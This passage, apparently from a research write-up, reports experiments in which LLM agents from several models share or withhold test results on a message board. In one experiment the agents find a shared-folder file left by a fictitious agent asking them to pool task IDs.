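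|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.629 | 0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.652 | 0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.679 | 0.104 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.617 | 0.012 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.577 | 0.001 |

Unlike the agents in the number task, several of these models shared information freely even though each agent was working for its own score. But the agents weren't trained on those scores, so training couldn't make silence more common the way it did under Jha and colleagues' individual rewards.

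GPT-6 Astra labelled each part of the messages by its function. Assertions made up 92% of Fable's contributions, and it neither requested information nor answered requests. Fable agents typically solved the task alone and then posted a summary, often too late for anyone to use. Astra and Sol requested information more often than Argon did, and their agents pooled test results and improved their predictions together.

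Argon gained the most and relied more on requests for action. Directives made up 18% of its contributions, compared with 9% for Astra and 8% for Sol. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold back their tests while it tried to find out which inputs mattered. The others waited and then ran tests that complemented its results. In a comparable Astra run, agents did not share results until they had used seven of their eight tests per function, which was too late to divide up the work. The comparison suggests that timing and planning can matter more than the number of questions, but the evidence comes from a few runs and from labels that no person checked.

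Eichhorn and colleagues also varied the number of tests per function. With only four, Sol and Astra gained little from the board, even though sharing should have been especially useful because five agents could have pooled up to 20 results for each function. In the conversations Eichhorn and colleagues read, agents often made broad requests for advice and then reported their own approaches. They rarely realised they had the same functions or asked each other for specific data.

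An agent has no reason to ask for another's results on a function unless it suspects that they both have it, but it can find that out by asking. In one run with eight tests, an agent asked whether everyone had the same task IDs, and another confirmed that they did. A short exchange like this could have shown the agents with four tests that pooling was possible.

For the last experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the message board and put a file in a shared folder that the instructions didn't mention. In the file, a fictitious agent asked others to post their task IDs and test results so they could look for matching functions. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna, a weaker model, wrote none in 30 runs, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the request. Some Fable agents dismissed it as irrelevant or potentially untrustworthy.

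When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. A request was therefore enough to start an exchange between some agents that otherwise stayed silent. But Eichhorn and colleagues didn't test a folder containing only another agent's results, so a tell might have worked just as well.
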